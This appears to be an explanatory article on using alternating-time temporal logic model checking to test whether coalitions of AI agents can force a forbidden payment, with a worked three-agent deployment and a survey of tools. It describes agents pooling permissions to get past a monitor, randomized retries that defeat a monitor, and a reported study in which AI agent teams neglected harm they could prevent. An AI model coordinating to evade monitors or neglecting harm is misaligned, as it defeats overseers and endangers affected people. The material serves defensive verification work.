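# Checking whether a coalition of AI agents can force a forbidden outcome, and re-checking after permissions change

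## The question, the model and a worked deployment

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about over time, no matter what the other agents do. An agent is any program that chooses actions, often a language model that calls tools such as a payment interface or a database. A computer can decide whether an ATL statement is true of a finite description of how the agents interact. The operator of a team of AI agents can therefore use ATL to state a security question precisely, such as whether some of the agents, acting together, could force an outcome that the operator forbids.

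The computer scientists Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced the logic in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, presented at a conference in 1997 and published in full in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2002. They wanted a language for specifying open systems, whose behaviour depends on their surroundings as well as their own state, and they created one by treating each run of a system as a play of a game.

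### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

Companies can already buy teams of AI agents. SAP's *Accounts Payable Assistant*, which handles supplier payments, coordinates several specialised agents. One takes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments, and another supplies risk information. The assistant's advertised uses also include verifying and activating suppliers' bank accounts. Anyone who runs such a team needs to rule out certain outcomes, such as money going to an account that no human approved.

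Segregation of duties is an old accounting control under which whoever sets up a payee should not also pay it. The 2024 draft of *Federal Internal Control Standards*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) writes for federal agencies, lists reallocating roles to strengthen this segregation as one possible response to fraud and improper payments. Those risks were also among the stated reasons for the final revision, GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). An operator can separate duties among AI agents in the same way, by giving one agent the tool that registers accounts and another the tool that pays. A single misbehaving agent then cannot both register a fraudulent account and pay it, but two acting together might, and inspecting either one alone will not reveal this.

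A coalition is a set of agents assumed to act together. The agents don't have to conspire. Two agents may act together by accident, or because the same malicious email has reached both.

Franco and Gershenson (2026) observe in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that people usually assess an agent's safety with simple input tests, filters, and blacklists or whitelists of tools. They prove that checking agents in isolation cannot establish whether a team is safe. In their construction, a sender transmits one fixed number, and a receiver runs a dangerous program only when a particular number arrives. Each is safe alone, because the sender runs no program and the receiver gets no message and stops. But if the sender transmits 7 and the receiver is waiting for 7, the dangerous program runs.

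The same construction shows that no list of certified agents can identify safe pairs, if a pair is to count as safe exactly when both members are on the list. The sender of 7 is harmless beside a receiver that waits for 8, so both must be on the list. The sender of 8 is harmless beside the receiver that waits for 7, so they must be on it too. The sender of 7 and the receiver that waits for 7 would then count as a safe pair, although they are unsafe together.

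Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a similar result for agents that pool their capabilities. A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), gives a telecoms example with a billing agent and a payment agent. Alur and colleagues had earlier made the underlying logical point that, for a property to hold in a composite system whatever happens, it is necessary but not sufficient that no component can break it alone.

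Franco and Gershenson's agents are fixed programs, and the question there is what those programs will do. An operator of language-model agents seldom knows that in advance but does control which tools each agent can call. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the permissions let a coalition force the forbidden outcome, meaning that the coalition has some way of acting that brings the outcome about whatever the outsiders do. The outsiders are all the agents, people and programs that are not in the coalition. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* that many security requirements take this form, requiring that unauthorised users be unable to compromise the system.

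### Model checking and the game model

Model checking answers such questions by computation. It takes a finite model of a system and a formula that states a property, and determines whether the formula holds in the model. The answer is typically yes or no, though an algorithm may also return every state in which the formula holds, so the operator can look up any starting point. Because the number of states is finite, a model checker can cover every sequence of events the model allows, including endless ones, whereas a test run tries only one. The answer is about the model, so somebody has to build one that fits the deployment.

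Engineers were using model checkers to debug industrial designs well before language-model agents existed. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), model checking is now the most common algorithm for verifying these agents, and temporal logic is the dominant way to specify their safety properties. For multi-agent systems in general, *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes ATL\*, a more expressive relative of ATL, as the dominant specification language of verification tools. Researchers still build such tools, such as *ATL\*AS* (2025).

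ATL needs a model in which several agents act at once. This is the concurrent game model, and Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, defines it by the following parts:

- a finite set of agents;
- a set of states, which has to be finite here so that a computer can check it;
- a table of available actions, d, in which d(a, s) is the set of actions that agent a can take in state s;
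- a transition table, o, which gives the next state for each state and each combination of available actions, one action per agent;
- labels, which mark the states where a basic fact such as "paid" is true.

In each step, all agents simultaneously pick one of their available actions each, and the transition table gives the next state. The set d(a, s) is never empty, so an agent always has an action available, even if that action is to wait. The table has exactly one next state for each combination of state and actions, so all uncertainty in the model comes from the agents' choices. If a payment interface sometimes fails, the modeller can add it as another agent whose actions are "work" and "fail".

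The table needs a row for every combination of the agents' actions, so it grows quickly. With ten agents and three actions each, a single state needs 59,049 rows.

### Strategies and what they force

A strategy specifies which action an agent takes in each situation. The simplest kind, a memoryless strategy, depends only on the current state, so agent a's strategy is a function σ from states to actions, with σ(s) in d(a, s) for every state s. Other strategies can depend on the whole history of the run. These history-dependent strategies add no power for ATL formulas if every agent sees the full state, so *Game-Theoretic Semantics for Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2016) defines the logic with memoryless strategies alone. The case where agents see only part of the state is harder.

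A joint strategy σ_A for a coalition A consists of one strategy for each member. Agents outside the coalition can still take any action available to them, so more than one run may be possible under the same joint strategy. The set out(s, σ_A) contains every run, meaning every infinite sequence of states, that can arise from state s while the members follow σ_A. The coalition can force a property from s if at least one joint strategy makes the property hold on every run in that set.

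The coalition's members commit to a plan first and the outsiders respond, so a plan counts only if it works whatever the outsiders do. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) assumes that agents inside the coalition cooperate and that all others compete with them. The members also need no actions in the model for exchanging messages or agreeing on a plan, because the definition starts from a joint strategy.

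In ATL, the coalition goes in double angle brackets, followed by an operator for time. In the table below, φ stands for a label or any larger formula.

| Formula | Exact condition in state s | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ X φ ("next") | Some σ_A makes φ true in the state right after s on every run in out(s, σ_A) | A can make φ true in the next step |
| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F φ ("eventually") | Some σ_A makes every run in out(s, σ_A) contain a state, possibly s itself, where φ is true | A can make sure that φ comes true, now or later |
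| ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G φ ("always") | Some σ_A makes φ true in every state of every run in out(s, σ_A), from s onwards | A can keep φ true for ever |

A formula may also use "not" (written ¬), "and" and "or", and one ATL formula may sit inside another. The logic has a fourth operator, "until", which can define "eventually", because "φ eventually holds" means that "true" holds until φ does.

Jamroga illustrates the operators with two robots and a carriage on a circular track with three positions, 0, 1 and 2. Robot 1 pushes clockwise and robot 2 anticlockwise, with equal force, so the carriage stays where it is when both push or both wait. Suppose it stands at position 0. Robot 1 alone cannot keep it there for even one step, because robot 2 may push when robot 1 waits and wait when robot 1 pushes. The same is true of robot 2. Together they can keep it there, so ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ X pos0 is true while both single-robot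 versions are false. The pair can also bring the carriage to any position they like, so ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩ F pos1, for instance, is true. Robot 1 alone can keep the carriage out of position 1 permanently by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ G ¬pos1 is also true.

Older temporal logics could express only that a property holds on all runs, which matches the empty coalition in ATL, or on some run, which matches the coalition of all agents. Alur and colleagues illustrate the gap with a shared-memory protocol in which a processor must never lose access to a memory cell. The older logics can require only that the processors can always cooperate to let processor a eventually read the cell, while an ATL formula containing ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ F read requires that a can eventually read it whatever the other processors do.

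### A permission as an entry in the table

Organisations already record permissions in a form close to d. In GAO's draft, managers communicate an authorisation by assigning capabilities to a person's credentials in the technology system. The operator of an AI team similarly lists which tools each agent may call. In the game model, a permission makes a given action available to a given agent in a given state. Granting it adds the action to d(a, s), and revoking it removes the action but leaves "wait" so that the set is never empty.

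A plain whitelist of tools doesn't specify the states in which each tool can be used, so the modeller has to add this information. If the whitelist allows an agent to pay, but the payment interface rejects any payee it has no record of, "pay" belongs in d only for the states where the payee is on record.

In an example from Alur and colleagues, changing one entry in the model makes a true formula false. Process a controls a variable x and process b controls a variable y. Both variables start false, and each process may switch its own variable to true. At the start ⟨⟨b⟩⟩ X y holds, because b can switch y. Now suppose b may switch y only once x is already true. The model changes only in the starting state, where b now has one available action instead of two, so the formula is false there.

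They also give a third version, in which b keeps its second action at the start, but the action works only if a switches x in the same step. The table of available actions is the original one, and the restriction is in the transition table. Process b still cannot switch y by itself, but a and b together can make y true in the next step, which they could not do in the second version. An operator who models a restriction therefore has to know whether the system withholds the call or accepts it and makes its effect depend on something else. The two kinds of restriction can limit a single agent in the same way but leave a pair of agents with different powers.

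### The payment deployment

Suppose a firm uses three agents to handle supplier payments, dividing the work as SAP's product does but in a simplified form. Agent P can register a payee account, and agent Q can make payments. Agent M is a monitor that can assess the account and also freeze it, a power SAP does not describe for its risk agent. Each agent can also wait. The model covers a single account. No human at the firm has approved its owner, and the operator forbids any payment to it.

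Four states are enough. The labels "registered", "paid" and "frozen" mark the facts that matter, and the last three columns are the table d.

| State | Situation | Labels | P can | Q can | M can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Account unregistered | none | register, wait | wait | wait |
| s1 | Account registered, nothing paid | registered | wait | pay, wait | freeze, wait |
| s2 | Paid (forbidden) | registered, paid | wait | wait | wait |
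| s3 | Frozen | registered, frozen | wait | wait | wait |

P's permission to register is the entry "register" in d(P, s0), and Q's permission to pay is the entry "pay" in d(Q, s1). Q cannot pay in s0 because the payment interface has no such payee yet. The model has eight transitions, one for each combination of choices: two in s0, four in s1 and one in each of the final states.

| State | P | Q | M | Next state |
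|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | register | wait | wait | s1 |
| s0 | wait | wait | wait | s0 |
| s1 | wait | pay | wait | s2 |
| s1 | wait | pay | freeze | s3 |
| s1 | wait | wait | freeze | s3 |
| s1 | wait | wait | wait | s1 |
| s2 | wait | wait | wait | s2 |
| s3 | wait | wait | wait | s3 |

States s2 and s3 are final, meaning that they lead only to themselves. Runs in ATL never stop, so a run that reaches s2 stays there forever.

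In the fourth row, Q pays and M freezes in the same step, and the freeze takes precedence. The operator would have to confirm that the firm's payment system works this way. A system that processed calls in order of arrival would need a different table, because it would sometimes let the payment through first. The model also omits details such as the amount of the payment, the odds that M notices anything, and any reason why P or Q would want to pay this account, because they don't affect what the agents can force.

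Some formulas are easy to read off the tables. In s0, ⟨⟨P⟩⟩ X registered is true because P can register the account and the other two agents can only wait. ⟨⟨P⟩⟩ G ¬registered is also true in s0, because P can keep the account unregistered forever by never registering it. The two formulas do not conflict, because P can do either but not both.

The operator's worry is that P and Q might act together, with M as the outsider. The forbidden outcome, as an ability of that coalition, is

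⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ F paid

evaluated in s0. Spelled out: there is a strategy for P and a strategy for Q such that every run from s0 in which both follow them reaches a state labelled "paid", whatever M does along the way. The operator wants this formula to be false. A false answer would cover each of the two on its own as well, since a strategy that worked for Q alone would still work with P in the coalition.

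In one run, P registers, Q pays, M waits, and the system reaches s2. But checking that such a run exists is not enough, because that amounts to checking ⟨⟨P, Q, M⟩⟩ F paid, which treats the monitor M as part of the coalition. The result is the same whether or not M has the power to freeze.

In this model, one could check the operator's formula by trying every memoryless joint strategy for P and Q. There are only four, because P has a real choice only in s0 and Q only in s1. But the number multiplies with every state that offers a choice. If both agents have two actions in each of ten states, there are more than a million joint strategies, so a practical algorithm has to avoid trying them one by one.

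## How the algorithm finds what a coalition can force

The standard algorithm for ATL avoids listing strategies by working backwards from the forbidden states. It starts with the set of forbidden states and repeatedly adds every state from which the coalition can force the next state to be in the set, until there are none left to add. The final set is the coalition's forcing region, which consists of all the states from which it can force the forbidden outcome. In the payment deployment, the operator then only has to check whether s0 is in the region.

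### The one-step operator and the backward iteration

Alur and colleagues build the algorithm on an operator called Pre. Given a coalition A and a set of states X, Pre(A, X) is the set of states from which A can force the next state to be in X. Let m stand for a combination of available actions, one for each member of A, and n for a combination of available actions of the outsiders. Then

Pre(A, X) = {s : for some m, the next state o(s, m, n) is in X for every n}

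Control theorists call these states the controllable predecessors of X (Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, 2008, *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*). The same m must work against every n. Q's payment in s1 therefore fails the test for X = {s2}, because M might freeze the account in the same step.

The whole procedure for a formula of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F forbidden fits in a few lines:

```
forcing_region(A, forbidden):
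    region = forbidden
    repeat
        new = all states s outside region
              for which can_force_next(A, s, region) is true
        region = region + new
    until new is empty
    return region

can_force_next(A, s, X):
    for each combination m of A's actions in s:
        if o(s, m, n) is in X for every combination n
           of the outsiders' actions in s:
            return true
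    return false
```

The lower function is a condensed version of the one-step test from *Concurrent Game Structures with Roles* (Pedersen, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues, 2013). The loop has to end because the model has finitely many states and every round except the last adds at least one.

The coalition can force the outcome from every state in the region. Suppose the program records the combination m that passed the test for each state it adds. If the members play the recorded actions, each step takes them to a state added in an earlier round, so they reach a forbidden state after at most as many steps as there were rounds. The recorded actions form a memoryless strategy, so the program finds an attack as well as determining whether one exists.

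The coalition cannot force the outcome from any state outside the region. When the loop stops, every such state has failed the test, so for each coalition move m the outsiders have some move n that leads to another state outside. Whatever strategy the coalition fixes, at least one run from such a state never enters the region.

### The payment deployment by hand

For the coalition {P, Q} in the original model, where M can freeze the account in s1, the region starts as {s2}, the only state labelled "paid". In s0, P can register the account, which leads to s1, or wait, which leads back to s0. Neither state is in the region. In s1, Q can pay, but M may freeze the account and send the run to s3. If Q waits, the run stays in s1 or goes to s3. State s3 leads only to itself. No state passes the test, so the loop stops after one round with the forcing region {s2}, and ⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ F paid is false in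 s0.

Now suppose M loses the freeze permission and can only wait in s1. In the first round, s1 passes the test because a payment by Q now leads only to s2, so the region grows to {s1, s2}. In the second round, s0 passes because P can register the account and reach s1, so the region grows to {s0, s1, s2}. In the third round, the only remaining state, s3, fails because it leads only to itself. The operator's formula is now true in s0, and the recorded attack is "P registers in s0, Q pays in s1". Revoking an outsider's permission made this attack possible without giving P or Q any new permission, so an operator cannot assume that every revocation is safe.

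The same procedure gives the forcing regions of all seven possible coalitions:

| Coalition | Region if M can freeze | Region if M cannot freeze |
|---|---|---|
| {P}, {M} or {P, M} | {s2} | {s2} |
| {Q} | {s2} | {s1, s2} |
| {P, Q} | {s2} | {s0, s1, s2} |
| {Q, M} | {s1, s2} | {s1, s2} |
| {P, Q, M} | {s0, s1, s2} | {s0, s1, s2} |

Neither P nor Q alone can force the payment from s0, with or without the freeze. Without the freeze, however, Q's region contains s1, so Q can force the payment alone once the account is registered, no matter who registered it or why. An operator who checked only s0 would miss this.

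The other ATL operators need only small changes. For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G φ, the program starts with all the states where φ is true and keeps deleting those from which A cannot force the next state to stay in the set. When formulas are nested, the program evaluates the inner one first and treats its result as a new label. For example, in the version without the freeze, the inner formula of ⟨⟨P⟩⟩ F ⟨⟨Q⟩⟩ F paid is true in s1 and s2. P can force s1 from s0, so the whole formula is true in s0. This means that P alone can reach a state from which Q alone can force the payment.

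### What the check costs

Alur and colleagues prove that a program can check an ATL formula in time proportional to m × ℓ, where m is now the number of transitions in the model and ℓ is the length of the formula. The simple loop above can be slower because it retests every remaining state in each round. A faster version keeps a counter for each combination of coalition actions in each state. The counter holds the number of outsider replies that still lead outside the region. When a state joins the region, the program lowers the counters of the combinations that can lead to it. A state joins as soon as one of its counters reaches zero, so the program handles each transition only once.

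In the payment model, the counter for "Q pays" in s1 starts at 2, one for each of M's replies. It drops to 1 because one reply leads to s2, and it stays at 1 because the other leads to s3, which never joins the set. Without the freeze, the counter starts at 1 and drops to 0.

Any computer can check eight transitions easily, but real models can be much larger. Ten agents with twenty actions each have 20¹⁰ joint moves in every state, or about ten trillion. A program that read a billion rows of the transition table per second would need almost three hours for a single state.

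The number of states can also become very large. Recording whether each of ten accounts is registered, approved, paid and frozen takes forty yes-or-no facts, and a model with forty independent facts has 2⁴⁰ states, about 1.1 trillion. Even using just one bit per state to mark which states are in the region would take 137 gigabytes.

The payment model is small because it covers one account. An operator with ten accounts can check them separately if events in one do not affect the others, but accounts that share a limit are not independent in this way. Suppose P can register two accounts in one step and Q can pay both in one step, but M can freeze only one account per step. P and Q can then force a payment to one of the two accounts, even though M can block the payment when either account is modeled alone.

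### Shorter descriptions of the same model

Nobody writes out trillions of table rows, so modellers use more compact descriptions. Laroussinie and colleagues study one in which each state has an ordered list of conditions, and the first condition that holds determines the next state. For s1 the list would be:

1. If M freezes, go to s3.
2. Otherwise, if Q pays, go to s2.
3. Otherwise, stay in s1.

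These lines replace four rows of the table. If the operator added seven agents whose actions made no difference in s1, the table could grow to trillions of rows, but the list would not change.

The check does not become correspondingly easier. To decide whether a state belongs to Pre(A, X), a program must now determine whether there is an m for which every n satisfies a formula. This problem is one level above the NP-complete problems in the polynomial hierarchy, on the usual assumption that the levels differ. Laroussinie and colleagues show that the full ATL check, with any number of agents, is Δ₃ᴾ-complete.

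Practical tools go further and leave the states unlisted as well. Van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge (2006), in *On the Complexity of Practical ATL Model Checking*, analyse a small modelling language in which each agent controls some yes-or-no facts and has a set of commands. One of P's commands might be "if the account is not registered, P may set 'registered' to true". The language is a simplified version of the one used by MOCHA, an early ATL model checker. Their results, next to those for longer descriptions, are as follows:

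| What the description lists | Formulas | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| All states and all transitions | ATL | Time proportional to transitions × formula length |
| All states, with conditions for the transitions | ATL | Δ₃ᴾ-complete |
| Only facts and commands | ATL with "next" as the only time operator | PSPACE-complete (needs no more than polynomial memory, but probably more than polynomial time) |
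| Only facts and commands | Full ATL | EXPTIME-complete (needs exponential time) |

The last result holds even with three agents. It means that for some models the running time must grow exponentially with the length of the description, whatever the algorithm. Van der Hoek and colleagues call the gap between this and the linear-time result a "huge gulf", and point out that the linear-time result requires a full list of states and a fixed number of agents. The two results are consistent because they measure time against descriptions of very different lengths. Both are worst cases, though, and the models people write in practice may have enough structure for a tool to exploit.

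One such structure is a pool of interchangeable agents. Pedersen and colleagues assign agents to roles and record only how many agents in each role choose each action. If all ten agents share a role and each has twenty actions, the number of joint moves per state falls from about ten trillion to 20,030,010. This works only if the next state depends on the counts alone. It would help with ten identical document readers but not with P, Q and M, which have different tools.

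A program can also compute and store in advance, for each state and coalition, the sets of next states that the coalition can enforce. *Efficient Model Checking for the Alternating-Time μ-Calculus via Effectivity Frames* (Hausmann, Humml and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. In s1, {P, Q} can enforce {s2, s3} by paying or {s1, s3} by waiting. To test whether s1 is in Pre({P, Q}, X), the program checks whether at least one of these sets is a subset of X, without going through the joint moves again.

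Hausmann and colleagues found that the benefit of storing the sets depends on how many joint moves have the same effect. In one test game, each agent picks a number, and the result depends only on the sum, reduced to one of ten values. As they gave the agents more moves, checking time with the stored sets stayed almost constant, while the direct method slowed down. In another game, almost every joint move has a different result, and computing the sets took more time than using them saved. The method therefore suits an operator who wants to check many formulas on one model in which most combinations of tool calls have the same effect as others.

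### Symbolic methods and the tools that use them

A symbolic model checker stores a formula that describes a set of states instead of listing its members. In the model with ten accounts and forty facts, account 1 is paid but not approved in about 275 billion states, and a formula with only two facts describes them all. Tools usually store such formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one fact at a time and share any identical parts. The backward iteration stays the same, but the program uses whole diagrams to compute Pre and to test whether the region has grown. This method isn't guaranteed to save space, because some sets have no small diagram.

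*ATL\*AS* compares its program that lists states individually with its symbolic program, using a counter that the agents try to bring to its maximum. This question has the same "eventually" form as the operator's. On a desktop computer, the first program needed more than 27 hours for a model with nearly 500,000 states, while the symbolic program finished a model with over 3 million states in less than an hour and a half. In both cases the runs ended after a fixed number of steps, and checking such runs takes considerably less computation than checking endless ones.

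They also compared the tool with MCMAS-SL[1G], an extension of the older model checker MCMAS. The task was to verify that each of several processes competing for a resource can ensure that it never waits for ever. With two processes, MCMAS-SL[1G] was faster, taking 0.15 seconds against 0.94. With six, it took 60,851.20 seconds, almost 17 hours, while *ATL\*AS* took 21.40 seconds, about 2,800 times less. The six-process model has only 257 states, so size alone does not explain these times. The property has to be stated in ATL\*, a richer logic that takes much more computation to check than ATL. An operator who can state the forbidden outcome in plain ATL, as in the payment deployment, avoids that extra computation.

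A cybersecurity scenario from the same work is closer to an operator's problem. One attacker moves among five servers, and two defenders can inspect, clean or restore them, drawing on a shared budget. In models with more than a million states, the symbolic program took less than an hour to check whether the attacker could force a compromise. The developers then repeated a check with different budgets to find the smallest that let the defenders guarantee the compromise was undone after ten steps. It was 10, 12 or 14 units, depending on the rule the defenders used to turn warning signs into suspicion. An operator could search in the same way for the fewest freezes M must be able to make. The model represented the defenders' limited view of the servers only through rules about which actions their suspicion allowed, and treating limited information exactly is much harder.

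MCMAS is the most popular model checker for multi-agent systems, according to Catta, Ferrando and Malvone in *Coalition Alternating-time Temporal Logic*. Users describe each agent separately by its local states, its actions, a rule that gives the available actions in each local state, and the effects of those actions. An operator would enter permissions in that rule. MCMAS combines the agents into one model and uses binary decision diagrams to check formulas in ATL and several other logics. Hausmann and colleagues report that MOCHA, another model checker, seems to be no longer available.

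VITAMIN is a newer open-source model checker made of separate parts that other programs can call. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) used it in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* to verify strategies proposed by the language model Qwen3-32B. Each strategy is an ordered list of rules, with a limit on its total size to keep it short enough for a person to follow. In the payment model without the freeze, P's list could be "if the account is not registered, register it; otherwise wait". Existing tools search for such strategies by trying every possible list, and the number of lists grows exponentially with the size limit.

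In a pipeline that combines a language model with the VITAMIN checker, the language model receives the game model and the goal and proposes a list of rules for each member of the coalition. VITAMIN accepts the proposal only if it achieves the goal whatever the agents outside the coalition do. Otherwise it returns a diagnosis, and the language model tries again. The pipeline reached 92% accuracy on 1,411 test cases. In 41 of the 113 cases counted as errors, the language model proposed a strategy that the checker rejected. In the other 72, it found no strategy, although an ordinary ATL check showed that the coalition had one, possibly longer than the limit allowed. These figures exclude 51 cases in which the output was cut off. The largest configuration had 50 states and a coalition of 11 agents, and took about 200 seconds.

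A strategy that the checker accepts is as trustworthy as the checker, however the language model found it. But a failed search doesn't show that P and Q cannot force a payment, because the language model may have missed the attack. Aruta and colleagues use an ordinary ATL check to identify the cases where no strategy exists at all, and report that it adds negligible time. That check alone tells an operator whether P and Q can force a payment. The language model is useful when they can and the operator wants to know whether the attack is simple enough for a manipulated agent to carry out.

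### Which coalitions to check

Each check is run on a coalition, and ten agents can form 1,023 of them. A coalition can force whatever any smaller coalition within it can force, just as {P, Q} can force whatever Q can. So if a coalition cannot force the forbidden outcome, neither can any smaller coalition within it. Catta and colleagues use this well-known result to simplify some of their checks.

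To rule out every coalition of up to three agents out of ten, an operator therefore needs to check only the 120 coalitions of exactly three, which cover all 175. With a limit of five agents, the operator needs 252 checks instead of 637. If one of these coalitions can force the outcome, the operator can check smaller groups within it to find the smallest group that can force it. For a payment from s0, that group is {P, Q} if M cannot freeze the account, and all three agents if M can.

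The operator has to set the limit on coalition size by judging how many agents might go wrong together, because the algorithm cannot determine it. Size isn't always the best criterion for choosing which coalitions to check. If six agents read the same inbox, one malicious email could reach all of them, so the operator should check those six as a coalition even if a limit of three seems enough for the others.

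Catta and colleagues automate the search with CATL, a version of ATL that doesn't require the user to name the coalition. A CATL formula can state that some coalition of at most n agents can force an outcome, or that some coalition that includes certain agents and excludes others can. ATL can express everything that CATL can, but the equivalent ATL formula may be exponentially longer because it has to name every coalition that fits. Their program generates the coalitions that meet the user's conditions, runs MCMAS on each and returns those that can force the outcome.

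They tested it on a model in which trains need a controller's permission to pass a gate. With ten trains and no limit on coalition size, the program took 382 seconds and found 1,023 coalitions that could get a train through. With a limit of two agents, it took 12 seconds and found ten, each made up of the controller and one train. A coalition can force anything that a smaller coalition within it can force, so these ten results imply all 1,023. Two more checks, one on all ten trains without the controller and one on the controller alone, would rule out every other coalition, so twelve well-chosen checks are enough to cover all 2,047.

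## What "cannot force" does and does not rule out

An operator who calls the account "safe" because P and Q cannot force a payment could mean at least four things, and not all of them are true in the payment model.

### Four claims about one account

| Claim | Formula in s0 | If M can freeze | If M cannot freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q cannot force a payment | ¬⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ F paid | True | False |
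| M can prevent a payment | ⟨⟨M⟩⟩ G ¬paid | True | False |
| No payment can happen, even if all agents cooperate | ¬⟨⟨P, Q, M⟩⟩ F paid | False | False |
| A payment is unlikely | None in ATL | No answer | No answer |

M can prevent a payment by freezing the account in s1, but a payment can still happen if M only waits. ATL cannot express that a payment is unlikely, and the model contains no probabilities from which to calculate how likely it is.

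If no payment can happen, every strategy of M prevents one. If M can prevent a payment, P and Q cannot force one. If they could, both sides could follow their strategies at once, and the resulting run would have to both include a payment and not include one. Neither implication holds in reverse. With the freeze, a payment can happen even though M can prevent it. A small change to the model, described below, produces a case where P and Q cannot force a payment and M cannot prevent one.

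As long as M can freeze the account, a payment from s0 requires M's cooperation. Alur and colleagues call such an outcome a "collaborative possibility", as opposed to an "adversarial possibility". An operator who wants to rule out the payment even with M's cooperation can sometimes use a simpler method called capability closure.

### A defence that nobody uses

The verdict on P and Q depends on what M can do, so it would be the same even if M never froze anything. M might overlook the account, crash, or leave the matter to someone else.

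In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied how well teams of AI agents prevent harm that a single agent would have prevented. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals, which conflicted by design, were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. The researchers gave the task either to a single agent or to a manager with eight coders, all running on the same model. They repeated each set-up about 30 times for each of five Claude models.

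With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

Every coder could run the combined program and edit files in the shared workspace, so the teams had the means to find and fix the problem. The transcripts for Mythos Preview show that teams tested the combined program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the average gap. This isn't a causal estimate, because the researchers observed the behaviours and did not assign them. The pattern was weaker in a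 second task, where the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The gap ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of it, which was not statistically significant.

In some runs of the sepsis task, the manager had instructions to make one coder the safety lead, in charge of the whole program's safety. On average, those teams' catch rate was 26 points higher than that of ordinary teams, which brought them level with single agents. Nobody's tools had changed, so a game model built from the agents' permissions would be identical for both kinds of team. On the recommender task, a safety lead alone made little difference on average. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy across both tasks. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible did not close the gap with single agents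 on the sepsis task.

These figures show that agents may fail to prevent harm even when they have the means to. We can't use them to predict how often M would fail to act, because M is the only monitor in the payment deployment and so resembles the safety lead more than an ordinary coder.

An operator who does not want to rely on M can add it to the coalition, but the payment model then fails the check even with the freeze. The operator could instead make M's inaction safe by having the payment interface hold every payment until M approves it. M could then prevent a payment just by waiting, so no payment would go through if M crashed or overlooked the account. The formula ⟨⟨M⟩⟩ G ¬paid is true in both designs, so the operator has to look at the strategy that makes it true to tell them apart.

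It also helps to know whether M can recover from a lapse. The formula

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ G (paid or ⟨⟨M⟩⟩ G ¬paid)

uses the empty coalition ∅ to cover every possible run. It means that M can still prevent a payment at any time before one has happened. It is true in the payment model with the freeze. M can therefore miss the registration, or wait for several steps in s1, and still stop the payment as long as it acts no later than Q does.

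### When neither side can force its goal

Suppose that in s1, Q must pay through one of two channels and M must block one of them. If M blocks the channel that Q uses, the account ends up frozen. Otherwise the payment goes through.

| Q pays through | M blocks | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | Channel 1 | s3 (frozen) |
| Channel 1 | Channel 2 | s2 (paid) |
| Channel 2 | Channel 1 | s2 (paid) |
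| Channel 2 | Channel 2 | s3 (frozen) |

P and Q cannot force a payment, because for each channel Q might pick, M has a block that stops it. M cannot guarantee that it will prevent a payment either, because whichever channel M blocks, Q has another one open. So ¬⟨⟨P, Q⟩⟩ F paid is true in s0, but ⟨⟨M⟩⟩ G ¬paid is false. Game theorists call such a game "not determined", meaning that neither side has a winning strategy.

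This can happen only because Q and M choose at the same time. If M saw Q's choice before blocking a channel, M could always stop the payment, and if Q saw the block first, Q could always pay. In a model where only one agent has a choice in each state, either the coalition can force the outcome or the outsiders can prevent it. When the choices are simultaneous, the verdict that P and Q cannot force a payment may depend on M guessing the right channel.

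Q can make that guess unreliable by choosing at random. If Q uses channel 1 with probability q and M blocks it with probability r, the payment goes through with probability

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

This probability is 1/2 whenever q is 1/2, whatever the value of r, so M cannot lower it. Likewise, Q cannot raise it when r is 1/2. So even if P and Q "cannot force" a payment to an account, the account can still receive one half of the time, however well M plays. Q does not need to be a skilled strategist, since language models usually pick their output partly at random.

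Retries make this much worse. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2007) describes a game in which one player throws a snowball at one of two windows while the other stands behind one of them. If the snowball misses, they play another round. A thrower who follows a fixed plan might miss forever, but one who picks a window by coin toss each round will eventually hit the other player with probability 1. The payment model behaves the same way if a blocked payment leaves the run in s1, where Q can try again. After ten random attempts, the probability that a payment has gone through is 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%. Under ATL, P and Q still cannot force a payment, because M might guess right every time.

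De Alfaro and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a player can be certain, or almost certain, of reaching a goal:

- **Sure:** some strategy reaches the goal on every run. This is what ATL means by forcing.
- **Almost-sure:** some strategy reaches the goal with probability 1, like the repeated coin tosses.
- **Limit-sure:** for any probability below 1, some strategy does better than that, though perhaps none achieves exactly 1.

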